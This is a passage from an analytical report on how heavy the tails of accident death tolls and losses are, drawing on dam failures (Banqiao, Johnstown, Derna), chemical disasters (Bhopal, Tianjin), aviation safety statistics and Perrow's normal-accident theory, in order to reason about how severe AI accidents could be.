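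An earlier paper on hydropower dams, *Application of a Bayesian hierarchical modeling for risk assessment of accidents* (2018), also excluded China. Its estimates of accident frequency differed by a factor of at most 2.3 between dam types and country groups. Death tolls vary by a factor of thousands, so the type of dam is a poor guide to how bad a failure will be.

Spada and Burgherr covered only OECD countries, so they did not have to exclude Banqiao. They found 16 fatal hydropower accidents with 116 deaths in half a century, and cautioned that an accident worse than any on record is still possible.

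### The same pattern in the United States

As with Banqiao, one disaster accounts for most of the deaths in the American record of dam failures. According to *Life Safety Consequences of Dam Failures in the U.S.*, from NPDP, a dam safety programme at Stanford University, 63 dam failures killed between 3,432 and 3,736 people from 1850 to 2016. The 1889 flood at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, killed 2,209 of them, or about 60 percent. The average fatal failure killed 54 to 59 people with Johnstown included and 20 to 25 without it.

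A share of 60 percent is typical of a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 0.55, the value that Wheatley and colleagues found for the cost of nuclear accidents. This suggests that the dominance of one disaster is a general feature of dam failures and not a peculiarity of China in the 1970s. It doesn't establish that dam failures have the same exponent, because the largest event's share varies widely between records.

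### Is it fair to remove Banqiao?

It is reasonable to treat Banqiao as a special case, partly because China's dams have become much more reliable. *Using the DEMATEL-VIKOR Method in Dam Failure Path Identification* puts the number of failures there at about 112 a year from 1954 to 1979, 27 a year in the next two decades and 4 a year from 2000 to 2016. Dams elsewhere show a similar trend. The International Hydropower Association's *Dam safety* gives a failure rate of 2.2 percent for dams built before 1950 and under 0.5 percent for later ones, though the older dams have also had longer to fail. Data quality is another reason. Evans and Rana's failure rate for large reservoirs is between 1.2 and 1.8 percent with China included and about 0.7 percent without it, but the Chinese figures are partly extrapolations.

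Most of this evidence concerns how often dams fail. It is a good reason to lower the frequency in a forecast, but it is little help in estimating how many people die when a large dam above a crowded valley breaks. If Chinese dams of the 1970s are too different to be relevant, an analyst should drop all of their failures, as Kalinina and her co-authors did, and not only the deadliest. Dropping one accident because of its size biases the severity distribution, and using that distribution for AI accidents would carry the bias over.

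Banqiao's purpose is a weaker reason to exclude it. The dam existed largely for flood control and irrigation, so one could argue that not all the deaths should be attributed to electricity. Dividing the deaths equally among each dam's purposes lowers hydropower's death rate, but changes neither its ranking among energy sources in ENSAD nor the size of the accident.

### Derna, 2023

On the night of 10 September 2023, Storm Daniel broke two dams above the Libyan city of Derna, which made it much harder to argue that such disasters belong to the past. Both dams were clay-filled embankments from the 1970s. Macleod thinks that the upper dam, 13 kilometres from the city, probably failed first and that the lower one, a kilometre from the city, could not hold the extra water. People had pointed out the lack of maintenance, but control of Derna changed hands repeatedly during Libya's civil war. The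 flood arrived at about 3 a.m. and swept whole neighbourhoods into the sea.

Early death tolls varied widely. PBS's *Flooding death toll climbs to staggering 11,300 in Libya’s coastal city* (2023) reported a Red Crescent figure of 11,300 dead and another 10,100 missing. In Africanews' *Libya flooding death toll soars to 11,300 in coastal city of Derna* (2023), the mayor feared 20,000 deaths, while a World Health Organization official suggested 7,000. By 28 November, the United Nations' information service ReliefWeb reported 4,352 confirmed deaths and around 8,000 people missing from the whole storm. If nearly all of the missing died, the storm killed about 12,000 people, most of them in Derna.

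That is almost half of Banqiao's official toll, even though the Derna dams failed 48 years later, when satellite forecasts and mobile phones were available. Even the confirmed deaths exceed those in every hydropower accident on ENSAD's list for 1970 to 2008 except Banqiao. But the Derna dams were built to control floods and supply water to farms, so a record limited to hydropower would leave them out.

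### Warning time and the people downstream

The death toll of a dam failure is the number of people in the water's path multiplied by the share of them who die, and both vary enormously. A small dam just above a town can kill more people than a large one above empty land. Only about 4 percent of dam failures in the United States have killed anyone, and most of the fatal failures were of dams no more than 15 metres high.

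The share of people in a dam flood's path who die depends on the depth and speed of the water, the time of day, the distance to high ground and, above all, how much warning they get. In the Swiss dam model that Burgherr and colleagues cite, two hours' warning cuts the death toll from at least 7,125 to between 2 and 27, a factor of at least 260, for the same dam and population. *Uncertainties in the risk assessment of hydropower dams* (Kalinina, Spada and colleagues, 2016) points out that there is no standard method for estimating deaths from a dam flood, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

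At its top speed of 50 kilometres an hour, the Banqiao wave would have reached Suiping in about 20 minutes, so a useful warning had to go out before the dam broke. The operators had watched the water rise for more than two days, but they had no working telephone. In the village of Qianhu, an estimated 63.5 percent of the residents died.

This multiplication helps explain why a single disaster can outweigh all the others. If the volume of water, the number of people below and the share who die can each vary a hundredfold, and the toll rises in proportion to each, the toll can vary a millionfold. Very few failures combine the worst of all three. Such failures are still more common than if the three were independent, because a storm that overfills a reservoir can also flood the roads and cut the telephone lines needed for warnings and evacuation.

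## How heavy is the tail of chemical and process-industry accidents?

Among chemical accidents, as among dam failures, one disaster was far deadlier than the rest. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed 3,787 people by one official count, about 30 percent of the deaths in a worldwide list of 85 deadly industrial accidents. Published tail exponents for deaths in such accidents range from about 0.4 to more than 2. An accident ten times deadlier is about 3 times rarer at the low end of that range and about 145 times rarer at the high end. Much of this disagreement arises because the lists include different accidents.

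### What each list leaves out

Much of the older research used the Major Hazard Incident Data Service (MHIDAS), a British collection drawn mainly from press reports and other public sources. It covers many countries, but small accidents were more likely to be included if they happened in English-speaking ones. Darbra and Casal (2004), who studied accidents in ports, had no data on financial losses for any of their cases. France's ARIA database includes many more minor events, most of them French. The European Union's register, eMARS, holds accidents that governments must report under the Seveso directives, the EU's laws on sites with large stocks of dangerous substances. It misses most accidents on roads and railways and at smaller sites.

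The Chinese government sorts accidents into four classes, which start at 1, 3, 10 and 30 deaths. For *Relative Risk of High-Danger Industries in China from 2004 to 2016*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2020) could find only the total number of accidents and deaths in each class. These totals don't show how many people died in each accident in the top class, which is needed to fit a tail. The statistics also omit accidents that injured people without killing anyone.

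The best-known list of financial losses is Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974*, which the insurance broker updates every two years. The 2026 edition covers property damage and clean-up at oil, gas and petrochemical sites up to the end of 2025. It leaves out injuries, deaths, legal claims and lost business, although lost business has typically cost about three times as much as the physical damage. Bhopal is not among the 20 largest losses, because the gas destroyed very little equipment.

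### Power laws fitted to deaths

Trujillo (2016), in *Industrial Accidents*, fitted a power law to the 85 accidents with at least 20 deaths in a list of 319 major accidents between 1917 and 2011. The tail exponent was 0.93, and the fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.1, so the true exponent could be above or below 1, and the mean could be finite or infinite. The list leaves out some accidents with 20 to 24 deaths, which probably makes the tail look heavier than it is. An accident qualified as major if it killed at least 25 people, so one with fewer deaths is included only if it injured or displaced enough people.

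*A Normal Distribution-Based Methodology for Analysis of Fatal Accidents* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies road and rail accidents involving hazardous goods. It also cites an earlier exponent of 0.84 by Vílchez, whose 1995 analysis with Casal and others used 5,325 chemical-industry and transport accidents from the MHIDAS database. The steepest curve comes from *Size–Frequency Distribution Characteristic of Fatalities Due to Workplace Accidents and Industry Dependency* (2025), which covers about a decade of Chinese accidents with hazardous chemicals. It uses a regression suited to counts and leaves out the smallest accidents, which often go unreported.

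| Accidents | Tail exponent | An accident 10 times deadlier is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Industry worldwide, 20 or more deaths | 0.93 | 8.5 |
| Chemical industry and transport, MHIDAS | 0.84 | 7 |
| Hazardous goods, US, Canada, Japan and three other rich countries | 1.11 | 13 |
| Hazardous goods, EU | 1.08 | 12 |
| Hazardous goods, other countries | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Hazardous goods on Chinese roads, 2000–2008 | 1.24 | 17 |
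| Hazardous goods on Chinese roads, 2013–2017 | 1.69 | 49 |
| Hazardous chemicals in China | 2.16 | 145 |

The exponent of 0.43 for poorer countries is probably too low. Accidents there may well be deadlier, but a small tanker fire is also much less likely to reach an international database than one that kills 100 people. The estimate is also doubtful because Ren and colleagues calculated a separate slope for each point on the F-N curve and averaged them, so a point based on one very large accident counts as much as one based on dozens of accidents.

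The exponent of 2.16 for Chinese chemical accidents has the opposite problem. Accidents with only a few deaths largely determine it, so it describes ordinary accidents well enough but is a poor guide to the largest. With that exponent, only 1 in 95 accidents with at least 20 deaths would kill 165 or more people, the toll of the 2015 explosion at Tianjin. With Trujillo's exponent, 1 in 7 would. China has had far fewer than 95 chemical accidents with at least 20 deaths in a decade, yet four years after Tianjin, an explosion in Jiangsu province killed nearly 80 people.

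None of these fits rules out a lognormal. The Chinese study rejected it because the points looked straight on a logarithmic graph, and Trujillo did not compare the power law with any alternative. *Predicting Incident Size from Limited Information*, a 1995 paper on disasters, industrial accidents and pollution, reports that lognormal curves can be difficult to fit to such data and that Pareto distributions fit several types of incident. But the lognormal did far better in Spada and colleagues' study of severe fossil-fuel accidents, many of which happened at refineries and pipelines.

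The shape of the tail may also have changed over time. *Power Law Behavior and Self-similarity in Modern Industrial Accidents* finds that the exponent rose markedly in recent years, using data for 1903 to 2012 from the international disaster database EM-DAT. A companion paper, *Entropy Analysis of Industrial Accident Data Series*, finds that describing deaths in the early years required two joined power laws. A rising exponent could mean that very deadly accidents have become rarer relative to small ones, or that the database now records more of the small ones.

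### Bhopal

The Bhopal plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and made pesticides from methyl isocyanate, a volatile and extremely poisonous liquid. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of the chemical. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while others blamed poor preparation for washing out pipes. The water reacted with the methyl isocyanate, giving off heat that sped up the reaction. Pressure in the tank forced open a relief valve, and most of the contents escaped within about two hours.

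Several safeguards could have prevented the release or made it smaller. A refrigeration unit could have kept the liquid cold enough to slow the reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby and too small for a release of this size. The flare tower could have burned some of the gas, but workers had removed a section of corroded pipe leading to it. The plant's water jets could not reach the top of the stack, where the gas was escaping.

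The gas was heavier than air. A light wind carried it close to the ground into crowded settlements next to the plant, where most people were asleep. They had no evacuation plan and did not know what the gas was or how to protect themselves. Many ran, which made them breathe more of it.

The authorities first counted 2,259 deaths at Bhopal and later confirmed 3,787. Trujillo mentions estimates of up to 20,000 that include deaths in later years, so, as with Chernobyl and Banqiao, the toll depends on whether we count delayed deaths. The 1947 explosion at Texas City in the United States, often ranked as the next-worst chemical accident, killed at least 581 people. Bhopal was about 6.5 times as deadly by the official count and 34 times by the highest estimate. The gap is smaller if we include the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Canada, which killed about 1,800 people, but that ship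 was carrying wartime explosives.

Bhopal is probably not a dragon king, at least by the official toll. With an exponent of 0.93, the largest accident on a list has about a 1 in 6 chance of being at least 6.5 times as large as the second. The chance that 85 accidents will include one with at least 3,787 deaths is nearly even. For at least 20,000 deaths, it falls to about 1 in 8, which is still unremarkable. Trujillo also repeated the fit without the ten deadliest accidents, and the new curve predicted them well.

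Trujillo extends the curve further, to an accident with 30,000 deaths about once in 1,000 years, and cites the growth of cities around hazardous plants as a reason to take this estimate seriously. The uncertainty in the exponent alone widens the interval to between roughly 230 and 4,300 years. Trujillo also notes that risk assessments of industrial plants always come out below the accepted limits while the historical curve lies above them, and infers that the assessments miss something. They may, but this argument is weaker because it compares a curve that adds up accidents at all the world's plants with a limit meant for a single site.

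### Why similar releases kill such different numbers

Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can explode in a fire, allows a rough comparison because the same substance has exploded near people many times.

| Explosion | Ammonium nitrate on site (tonnes) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 1947 | 2,100 on the first ship | At least 581 |
| Toulouse, 2001 | 300 | 30 |
| Tianjin, 2015 | 800 | 165, and 8 missing |
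| Beirut, 2020 | 2,750 | About 220 |

Beirut's port warehouse held more ammonium nitrate than the ship at Texas City, but the explosion killed less than half as many people, perhaps partly because much of the material never exploded. At Texas City, the burning ship had drawn a crowd to the dock, and the blast set fire to chemical works and oil tanks along the waterfront. A second ship carrying ammonium nitrate blew up the next day. At Tianjin, more than half of the dead were firefighters who had come to put out the first fire.

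A fire can also work as a warning. In 1988 a plant in Henderson, Nevada, that made an ingredient of rocket fuel caught fire and then exploded twice, the second time with the force of 235 tons of TNT. Most of the workers had already fled, and only two people died. Marsh puts the property damage at $893 million, close to the $969 million at Jiangsu, where about 40 times as many people died.

Timing also matters for flammable gas. A leak that ignites immediately usually burns at its source, but one that first mixes with air can explode. At Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, a cloud of ethylene and isobutane spread for about a minute before it ignited. The explosion destroyed two production units and burst nearby pressurised tanks. At Flixborough in England in 1974, a ruptured pipe released 30 tons of hot cyclohexane, and the explosion killed 28 workers. The main office block was empty because it was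 a Saturday.

Escalation, in which one unit sets off the next, can turn a modest release into a very large loss. In 1978 a leak at a Texas City refinery caught fire, and a 5,000-barrel storage sphere failed in less than five minutes. Ten more tanks failed within 20 minutes. Fragments started new fires and hit the firewater tank and the electric pumps, leaving only two diesel pumps for firefighting.

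Mignan and colleagues mapped how one event triggered another in 1,187 severe accidents at refineries, tankers and gas networks. The most common link was an explosion starting a fire, seen more than 150 times. Human error was the main starting point, and chains of up to five events played a significant role. Because the data include only severe accidents, we can't use them to estimate how often a small fire stays small. Escalation may also matter less for deaths than for property. Earlier studies cited by Ren and colleagues found that accidents with these domino effects had only slightly worse consequences for people.

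As with dams, the size of a chemical accident is roughly the product of several factors, in this case the amount released, the number of people within reach and the share of them who fail to escape. Multiplying many independent factors gives something close to a lognormal distribution, but if the factors are related, the result can resemble a power law over a wide range of sizes.

### Property losses have a lighter tail

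The 100 losses on Marsh's list total about $55 billion, adjusted for inflation. The largest is the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, at $2.53 billion. That is under 5 percent of the total, compared with nearly 60 percent for Fukushima in the 2015 list of nuclear accidents.

A simple calculation from the list shows that the tail gets thinner among the largest losses. The 98th-largest loss is $248 million and the 20th is $837 million, which implies an exponent of about 1.3 between them. If that exponent held further up, about five losses should have reached the size of Piper Alpha, but only Piper Alpha did. For the top 20 alone, the Hill estimator gives an exponent of 4.3, with a standard error of about 1. A lognormal, or a Pareto distribution with a ceiling, would therefore describe these losses better than a plain Pareto. A ceiling is plausible because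 the amount of property on and around a site roughly limits how much an accident can destroy.

The ceiling applies only to physical damage. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP more than $60 billion, mostly in claims, settlements and fines, but it is not in Marsh's top 20. This limits the use of the list's tail for AI accidents, because software failures often destroy no property, and most of their cost would fall in the categories that Marsh leaves out.

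### Have chemical accidents become rarer or smaller?

The effect of the safety rules is hard to measure. The first Seveso directive dates from 1982 and the main American process-safety rules from the 1990s, but systematic reporting largely began with the rules, so there is little earlier data for comparison. Plants under the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule reported about 150 accidents a year from 2004 to 2013 and about 100 a year from 2016 to 2020, but the number of plants covered also fell. Older databases don't solve the problem. In MHIDAS, for example, Darbra and Casal found that 59 percent of the port accidents came from the most recent decade, and better reporting could account for much of that.

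China's record has improved more clearly. Deaths from accidents with hazardous chemicals fell overall between 2004 and 2016, according to Zhang and colleagues, despite a spike in 2015 from the Tianjin accident. The estimated exponent for accidents involving hazardous goods on Chinese roads rose from 1.24 to 1.69, which would mean that the worst accidents became relatively rarer, but the ranges around the two estimates overlap.

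Some researchers want to use the exponent to monitor safety. *The Use of the Pareto Shape Parameter as a Leading Indicator*, a 2008 conference paper, reports that it changed over time in a large set of process-safety incidents. For Chinese chemical accidents it moved between 1.7 and 2.7 from year to year, though much of that could be chance. According to the Chinese study, cutting the number of small accidents will also reduce the number of large ones because both lie on the same line, although the line can tilt and fewer small accidents might make people complacent. BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005, so a good record on small accidents can coexist with a serious risk of a large one.

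The largest property losses have not fallen steadily. Insurance Journal's *Marsh Concludes Energy Sector Applies Risk Lessons from Past Losses* (2010) reported Marsh's finding that energy and chemical companies were having fewer and less severe major losses. But Intelligent Insurer's *Largest losses for energy sector occurred in past two years* (2020) reported that eight of the 100 largest losses had happened in 2018 and 2019. The next two years added only two losses to the list, and ProgramBusiness described their combined cost as the lowest for any two-year period since 1995–96.

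In the 2026 edition, 54 of the 100 losses date from the 2000s and 2010s and only four from the 2020s. At the earlier rate we would expect about 16 in six years, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. It may shrink, since Marsh sometimes adds losses years after they happen, and several accidents from 2024 and 2025 are still under investigation. The only new entry from those two years, a refinery fire in California in February 2025, cost $950 million and entered the list in tenth place. No loss since 1989 has exceeded those at Piper Alpha and Pasadena, even though the industry has grown much larger.

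## Did safer aviation and transport also end the very large accidents?

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. No aviation accident has killed as many since, although airlines now carry far more passengers. The usual safety statistics measure a passenger's chance of dying, which can fall because crashes become rarer or because each crash kills fewer people. We need to know which of the two happened before using aviation's severity distribution to estimate the size of AI accidents.

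### The falling risk of dying on a flight

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, divides the number of passengers killed on commercial flights by the number of times passengers board a plane. He has updated the series several times, most recently in a 2024 paper with Jan Reig Torra. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the results:

| Period | Passenger deaths |
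|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 per 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding has fallen by about 7 percent a year, which halves it every decade, and is now 39 times lower than at the start of the series. The series counts deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and it combines countries with very different safety records. In 2018–22 the death rate per boarding in the countries with the worst records was 36.5 times the rate in the safest group.

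The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reported in July 2026 that fatal accidents on scheduled flights fell from 10 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The 2025 deaths amount to 78 per billion passengers, or 1 per 13 million, close to Barnett's latest figure. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–16. But its measure of a passenger's risk per flight may have stopped improving. The five-year average fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was 0.12 again in 2025 (IATA, *2025 Full Year Accident Update*, 2026).

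These totals leave out business jets and light aircraft. *Авиакатастрофы участились* ("Air crashes have become more frequent"; Kitova, 2026) gives 499 deaths in all civil aviation in 2025, down from 1,155 in 2001. The article followed a Learjet crash on a busy motorway on 1 November 2026. The crash killed all nine people aboard and will not appear in IATA's figures.

### Boardings, flights and kilometres

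*Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) found that measuring risk per flight overstates the danger to passengers. This measure, which Barnett used for most of his career, adds up the share of passengers killed in each crash and divides by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone aboard therefore counts the same whether the plane was full or a third full, which seems fair because the number of empty seats has nothing to do with safety. But between 2008 and 2017, planes with fatalities carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 for all flights. In rich countries, the risk was 1 in 21.6 million per flight but 1 in 28.8 million per boarding.

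IATA's "fatality risk" is a per-flight measure of the older kind. In 2025 it was 0.17 per million flights, equivalent to losing everyone on board about 6.6 of the year's 38.7 million flights. The Air India crash that June accounted for one of those 6.6, or 15 percent of the year's fatality risk, but 61 percent of the deaths on board. The measure is useful for comparing airlines, but it hardly reflects the size of an accident.

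Rates per kilometre exaggerate how safe flying is compared with driving. Barnett calls the length of a flight "virtually unrelated" to its risk, so a 5,000-kilometre flight looks ten times safer per kilometre than a 500-kilometre one. *IATA Safety Report 2025* (newmobility.news, 2026) puts the risk of a fatal accident per kilometre about 100 times higher in a car than in a plane.

### Rarer accidents or smaller ones?

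The simplest test is to divide deaths by the number of fatal accidents. Hayes, who directs safety research at the aviation data company Cirium, counts accidents that killed passengers, while ICAO and IATA each use their own definition of a fatal accident.

| Source and period | Fatal accidents per year | Deaths per year | Deaths per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes, 2000–09 | 14.7 | 680 | 46 |
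| Hayes, 2010–19 | 8.6 | 304 | 35 |
| Hayes, 2020–24 | 3.6 | 137 | 38 |
| IATA, 2021–25 | 6 | 198 | 33 |
| IATA, 2025 | 8 | 394 | 49 |
| ICAO, 2024 | 10 | 296 | 30 |
| ICAO, 2025 | 4 | 387 | 97 |

In Hayes's data, accidents became about four times rarer between the 2000s and the early 2020s, while deaths fell by a factor of five, so most of the improvement came from crashes becoming rarer. The average crash also became slightly less deadly, but a single accident can change that average substantially. Without the Jeju Air Boeing 737 crash at Muan, South Korea, which killed 175 passengers in December 2024, the average for 2020–24 would be 30 deaths per crash instead of 38.

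Only figures from the same source are comparable. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives averages of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents and 173 deaths on board a year for 2020–24, or 15 deaths per accident. Boeing's figures for 2005–14, which the Flight Safety Foundation also published, work out at 55 deaths per accident. The *2025 Safety Report* figure is probably lower because it includes more small crashes, whereas Boeing's covers only jets.

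A second measure of severity, the share of accidents that kill anyone, has barely changed. By IATA's count, it was 16 percent in 2025 and about 15 percent for the previous ten years combined. We might have expected it to fall even without any real progress, because more and more minor events count as accidents. An event qualifies if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and IATA has not raised the $1 million limit for inflation since 2005.

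The shape of the tail is also evidence that accidents did not get smaller. *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents* (Tseng, Lee and Li, 2009) plotted how often plane accidents between 1978 and 2007 killed each number of people. From 5 to 200 deaths, the frequencies roughly followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.4 to 0.6. The exponent tended to fall from decade to decade, so the tail became heavier. Over the same three decades, Barnett's risk per boarding fell by a factor of 3.6.

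Three airliner accidents killed more than 200 people each in the 2000s: American Airlines 587 in 2001, China Airlines 611 in 2002 and Air France 447 in 2009. They were 2 percent of the 147 accidents Hayes counted for that decade. At that rate, about two of the 104 accidents from 2010 to 2024 would have been this deadly. There were none, or one if the unexplained disappearance of Malaysia Airlines 370 was an accident. The Air India crash in 2025 came after this period. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with very large crashes becoming rarer roughly in step with all the others.

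### What happens when the accident rate halves

Suppose airlines have ten fatal crashes a year, averaging 40 deaths each, and that 2 percent of the crashes kill at least 200 people and 0.1 percent kill at least 400. The table compares two ways of halving the expected number of deaths.

| | At first | Half as many crashes | Half as many deaths in each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes per year | 10 | 5 | 10 |
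| Expected deaths per year | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of crashes with 200 or more deaths | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of such a crash within a year | 18% | 9.5% | 1% |
| Chance of such a crash within ten years | 86% | 63% | 9.5% |

The chances come from the Poisson formula 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate of 200-death crashes and t is the number of years. Halving the number of crashes lowers λ from 0.2 to 0.1, so a 200-death crash happens every 10 years on average instead of every 5, but each crash is still as likely to be that bad. Aviation's history looks much more like the middle column than the last one.

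Periods without a large accident are therefore poor evidence that such accidents have ended. Even at the original rate, 14 percent of decades would have no 200-death crash, and at the halved rate 37 percent would have none. *World Airline Safety* (Barnett 2019) reports that airlines carried four billion passengers in 2017 and accidents killed seven of them. Malaysia's airlines had no deaths between 2000 and 2007, then lost two large aircraft in 2014, one of them shot down. Over the 15 years as a whole, Malaysia's record did not differ significantly from that of comparable countries.

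The example also assumes that traffic stays the same. If airlines halve the risk per flight but fly twice as often, they will have as many crashes as before. Hayes estimates that passenger numbers more than tripled between 1990 and 2024. Yearly deaths still fell by about 80 percent, because the risk to each passenger fell to a seventeenth of its earlier level. Trout and colleagues found that AI usage, by contrast, grew faster than incidents per use fell.

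### Why deaths have a low ceiling

In many of the worst crashes almost everyone aboard dies, so the size of the aircraft largely determines the death toll. At Muan only two of the 181 people aboard survived. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Tenerife was deadlier than either because it involved two jumbo jets, with 644 people aboard between them.

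Tseng and colleagues think that aircraft sizes alone could produce the heavy tail. They assumed that every plane is equally likely to crash and that a crash is equally likely to kill any number of people from one to the plane's capacity. Because there are many small planes and a few very large ones, a simulation with realistic capacities gave a power law. Its tail exponent was 0.2, or 0.3 when they assumed three domestic flights, mostly on smaller planes, for every international one. Both are below the observed 0.4 to 0.6. Barnett's finding that fatal crashes involve planes with fewer passengers than average could explain part of the gap. The model produces a heavy tail without the chain of escalating failures that Sornette and colleagues proposed for nuclear accidents, so similar exponents need not have similar causes.

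Aircraft capacity also explains why such a heavy tail does so little harm. If death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5 from one death up to a ceiling of c, the average toll is exactly √c. With Tenerife's 583 deaths as the ceiling, the average is 24. With a ceiling of 10,000, it would be 100. Two full Airbus A380s, the largest airliners, could carry about 1,700 passengers, so an accident could be worse than Tenerife, but not much more than three times as bad unless many people died on the ground. Deaths on the ground are usually few, averaging 2.2 a year from 2020 to 2024, compared with 173 on board.

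Airports can also make individual crashes less deadly. The Jeju Air plane landed on its belly, ran off the end of the runway and hit a concrete structure supporting a navigation antenna. IATA's director general said that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made several otherwise survivable accidents fatal. If airports replaced them with structures that break on impact, more people would survive when a plane ran off the runway, though this wouldn't prevent such accidents.

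### How aviation learned from small failures

Barnett and Reig Torra measured the decline but did not try to explain it in detail. Barnett suggests it came from a combination of technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of bodies like the US National Transportation Safety Board. These causes are hard to separate because airlines adopted the improvements over the same decades.

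The Chicago Convention, a treaty that almost every country has joined, requires states to investigate accidents and report their findings. At Tenerife, after a confused radio exchange, one captain began his take-off without clearance while the other plane was still on the runway. Controllers and pilots now say "take-off" only when giving, repeating or cancelling clearance for one. But IATA found that, for accidents between 2019 and 2023, states had completed only 63 percent of the reports as the treaty requires, and only 19 percent in Africa. Africa also had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights compared with 1.32 worldwide. The missing reports are not necessarily the cause, because weak regulators could explain both figures.

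The aviation industry can learn about dangers before they cause a crash. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA. Pilots use simulators to practise emergencies that are too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Aircraft have redundant engines, controls and instruments, so the plane can usually land after a single failure and engineers can examine the broken part. Regulators also certify each design before it carries passengers, though they missed the flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software.

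All of this depends on a huge number of similar flights. In 2025 there were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, and 43 of them killed nobody. The nuclear industry has had only five damaged cores to learn from. An AI developer could copy aviation's reporting and investigation, but would find it harder to collect comparable cases if its systems changed every few months.

Frequent small accidents are a good guide to large ones only when the two share causes. The most common accidents in 2025 included tail strikes, in which the tail scrapes the runway, and damage on the ground. Eliminating both would save very few lives. The year's only accident in which the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground caused more than 10 percent of the deaths in ICAO's data. ICAO therefore concentrates on the types of accident that have killed the most people. One of them is the runway incursion, in which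 an aircraft, vehicle or person is on an active runway by mistake, as at Tenerife. ICAO recorded no runway incursion accidents in 2025, although MIT News mentions several recent near-collisions on American runways.

### Cars, trains and ships

Road accidents kill far more people than air crashes, but most fatal ones kill only one or two people. The World Health Organization estimates that road accidents kill about 1.19 million people a year, or as many every three hours as airliner accidents killed in all of 2025. Tseng and colleagues found that the number of fatal car accidents per day in the United States followed a bell curve once they separated the days of the week. Because there are so many small accidents, averages are reliable, and no single crash noticeably changes a large country's yearly total.

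Trains are the closest to planes in safety, according to newmobility.news, but their accidents vary greatly in size. *Statistical Assessment of Safety Levels of Railway Operators* (2020) cites ten years since 1980 in which Europe had exactly three severe accidents at level crossings. Yearly deaths from those accidents ranged from 3 to 33. The paper recommends comparing railways by their number of accidents, because the number of deaths varies more. Accident counts are good for detecting a change in frequency, but a railway that relied on them could miss that its accidents were becoming deadlier.

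A shipping accident can kill many more people than a plane crash. The Doña Paz collision of 1987 killed 4,386 people, 7.5 times as many as Tenerife. The ferry was carrying more than twice as many people as its licence allowed, which would be impossible on an airliner. The largest cruise ships now carry nearly 10,000 passengers and crew, so a shipping accident could be far deadlier than the Doña Paz, however rarely ships sink.

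The limits on deaths do not apply to financial losses. Chen and Wang cite a tail exponent of about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses and 1 for some aircraft insurance, both low enough to imply an infinite mean. The aircraft figure is weaker evidence than an exponent fitted to actual losses, because it is a default value in the Swiss regulator's solvency test for insurers. A crash can lead to lawsuits and the grounding of other planes of the same type, so its cost can keep growing after the death toll is final.

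## Do complexity and tight coupling make large accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some industries can never eliminate serious accidents. He described accidents in which several small failures, each harmless on its own, combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. He called them "normal" because they follow from the way a system works, even if they are rare. Several authors now apply his argument to AI. But the argument is mainly about whether accidents will happen, and its implications for their size are less clear. Frequency can change without much change in size. Airlines, for example, have made crashes far rarer without making the typical crash much smaller.

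### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory in a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor there had two loops of water. Water in the first loop passed through the core under high pressure and carried away its heat. That heat turned the water in the second loop to steam, which drove a turbine. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, four things went wrong:

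1. The pumps that fed the second loop stopped. Workers had been clearing a blockage nearby, and a little water, perhaps a cupful, had probably leaked into the air lines that controlled some valves.
2. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because a valve on each of their two pipes was closed. Workers may have forgotten to reopen the valves after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights.
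3. Pressure rose in the first loop, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as intended. The valve then stuck open.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact, the light depended only on the signal sent to the valve and not on the valve's position.

All four failures happened within 13 seconds, according to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for an Ohio University course. The reactor had shut down automatically by then, but the core was still producing about 6 percent of its normal heat.

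Water was now escaping through the relief valve, and the operators had no gauge for the level in the core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a gauge had seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the first loop. When the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the core was losing water.

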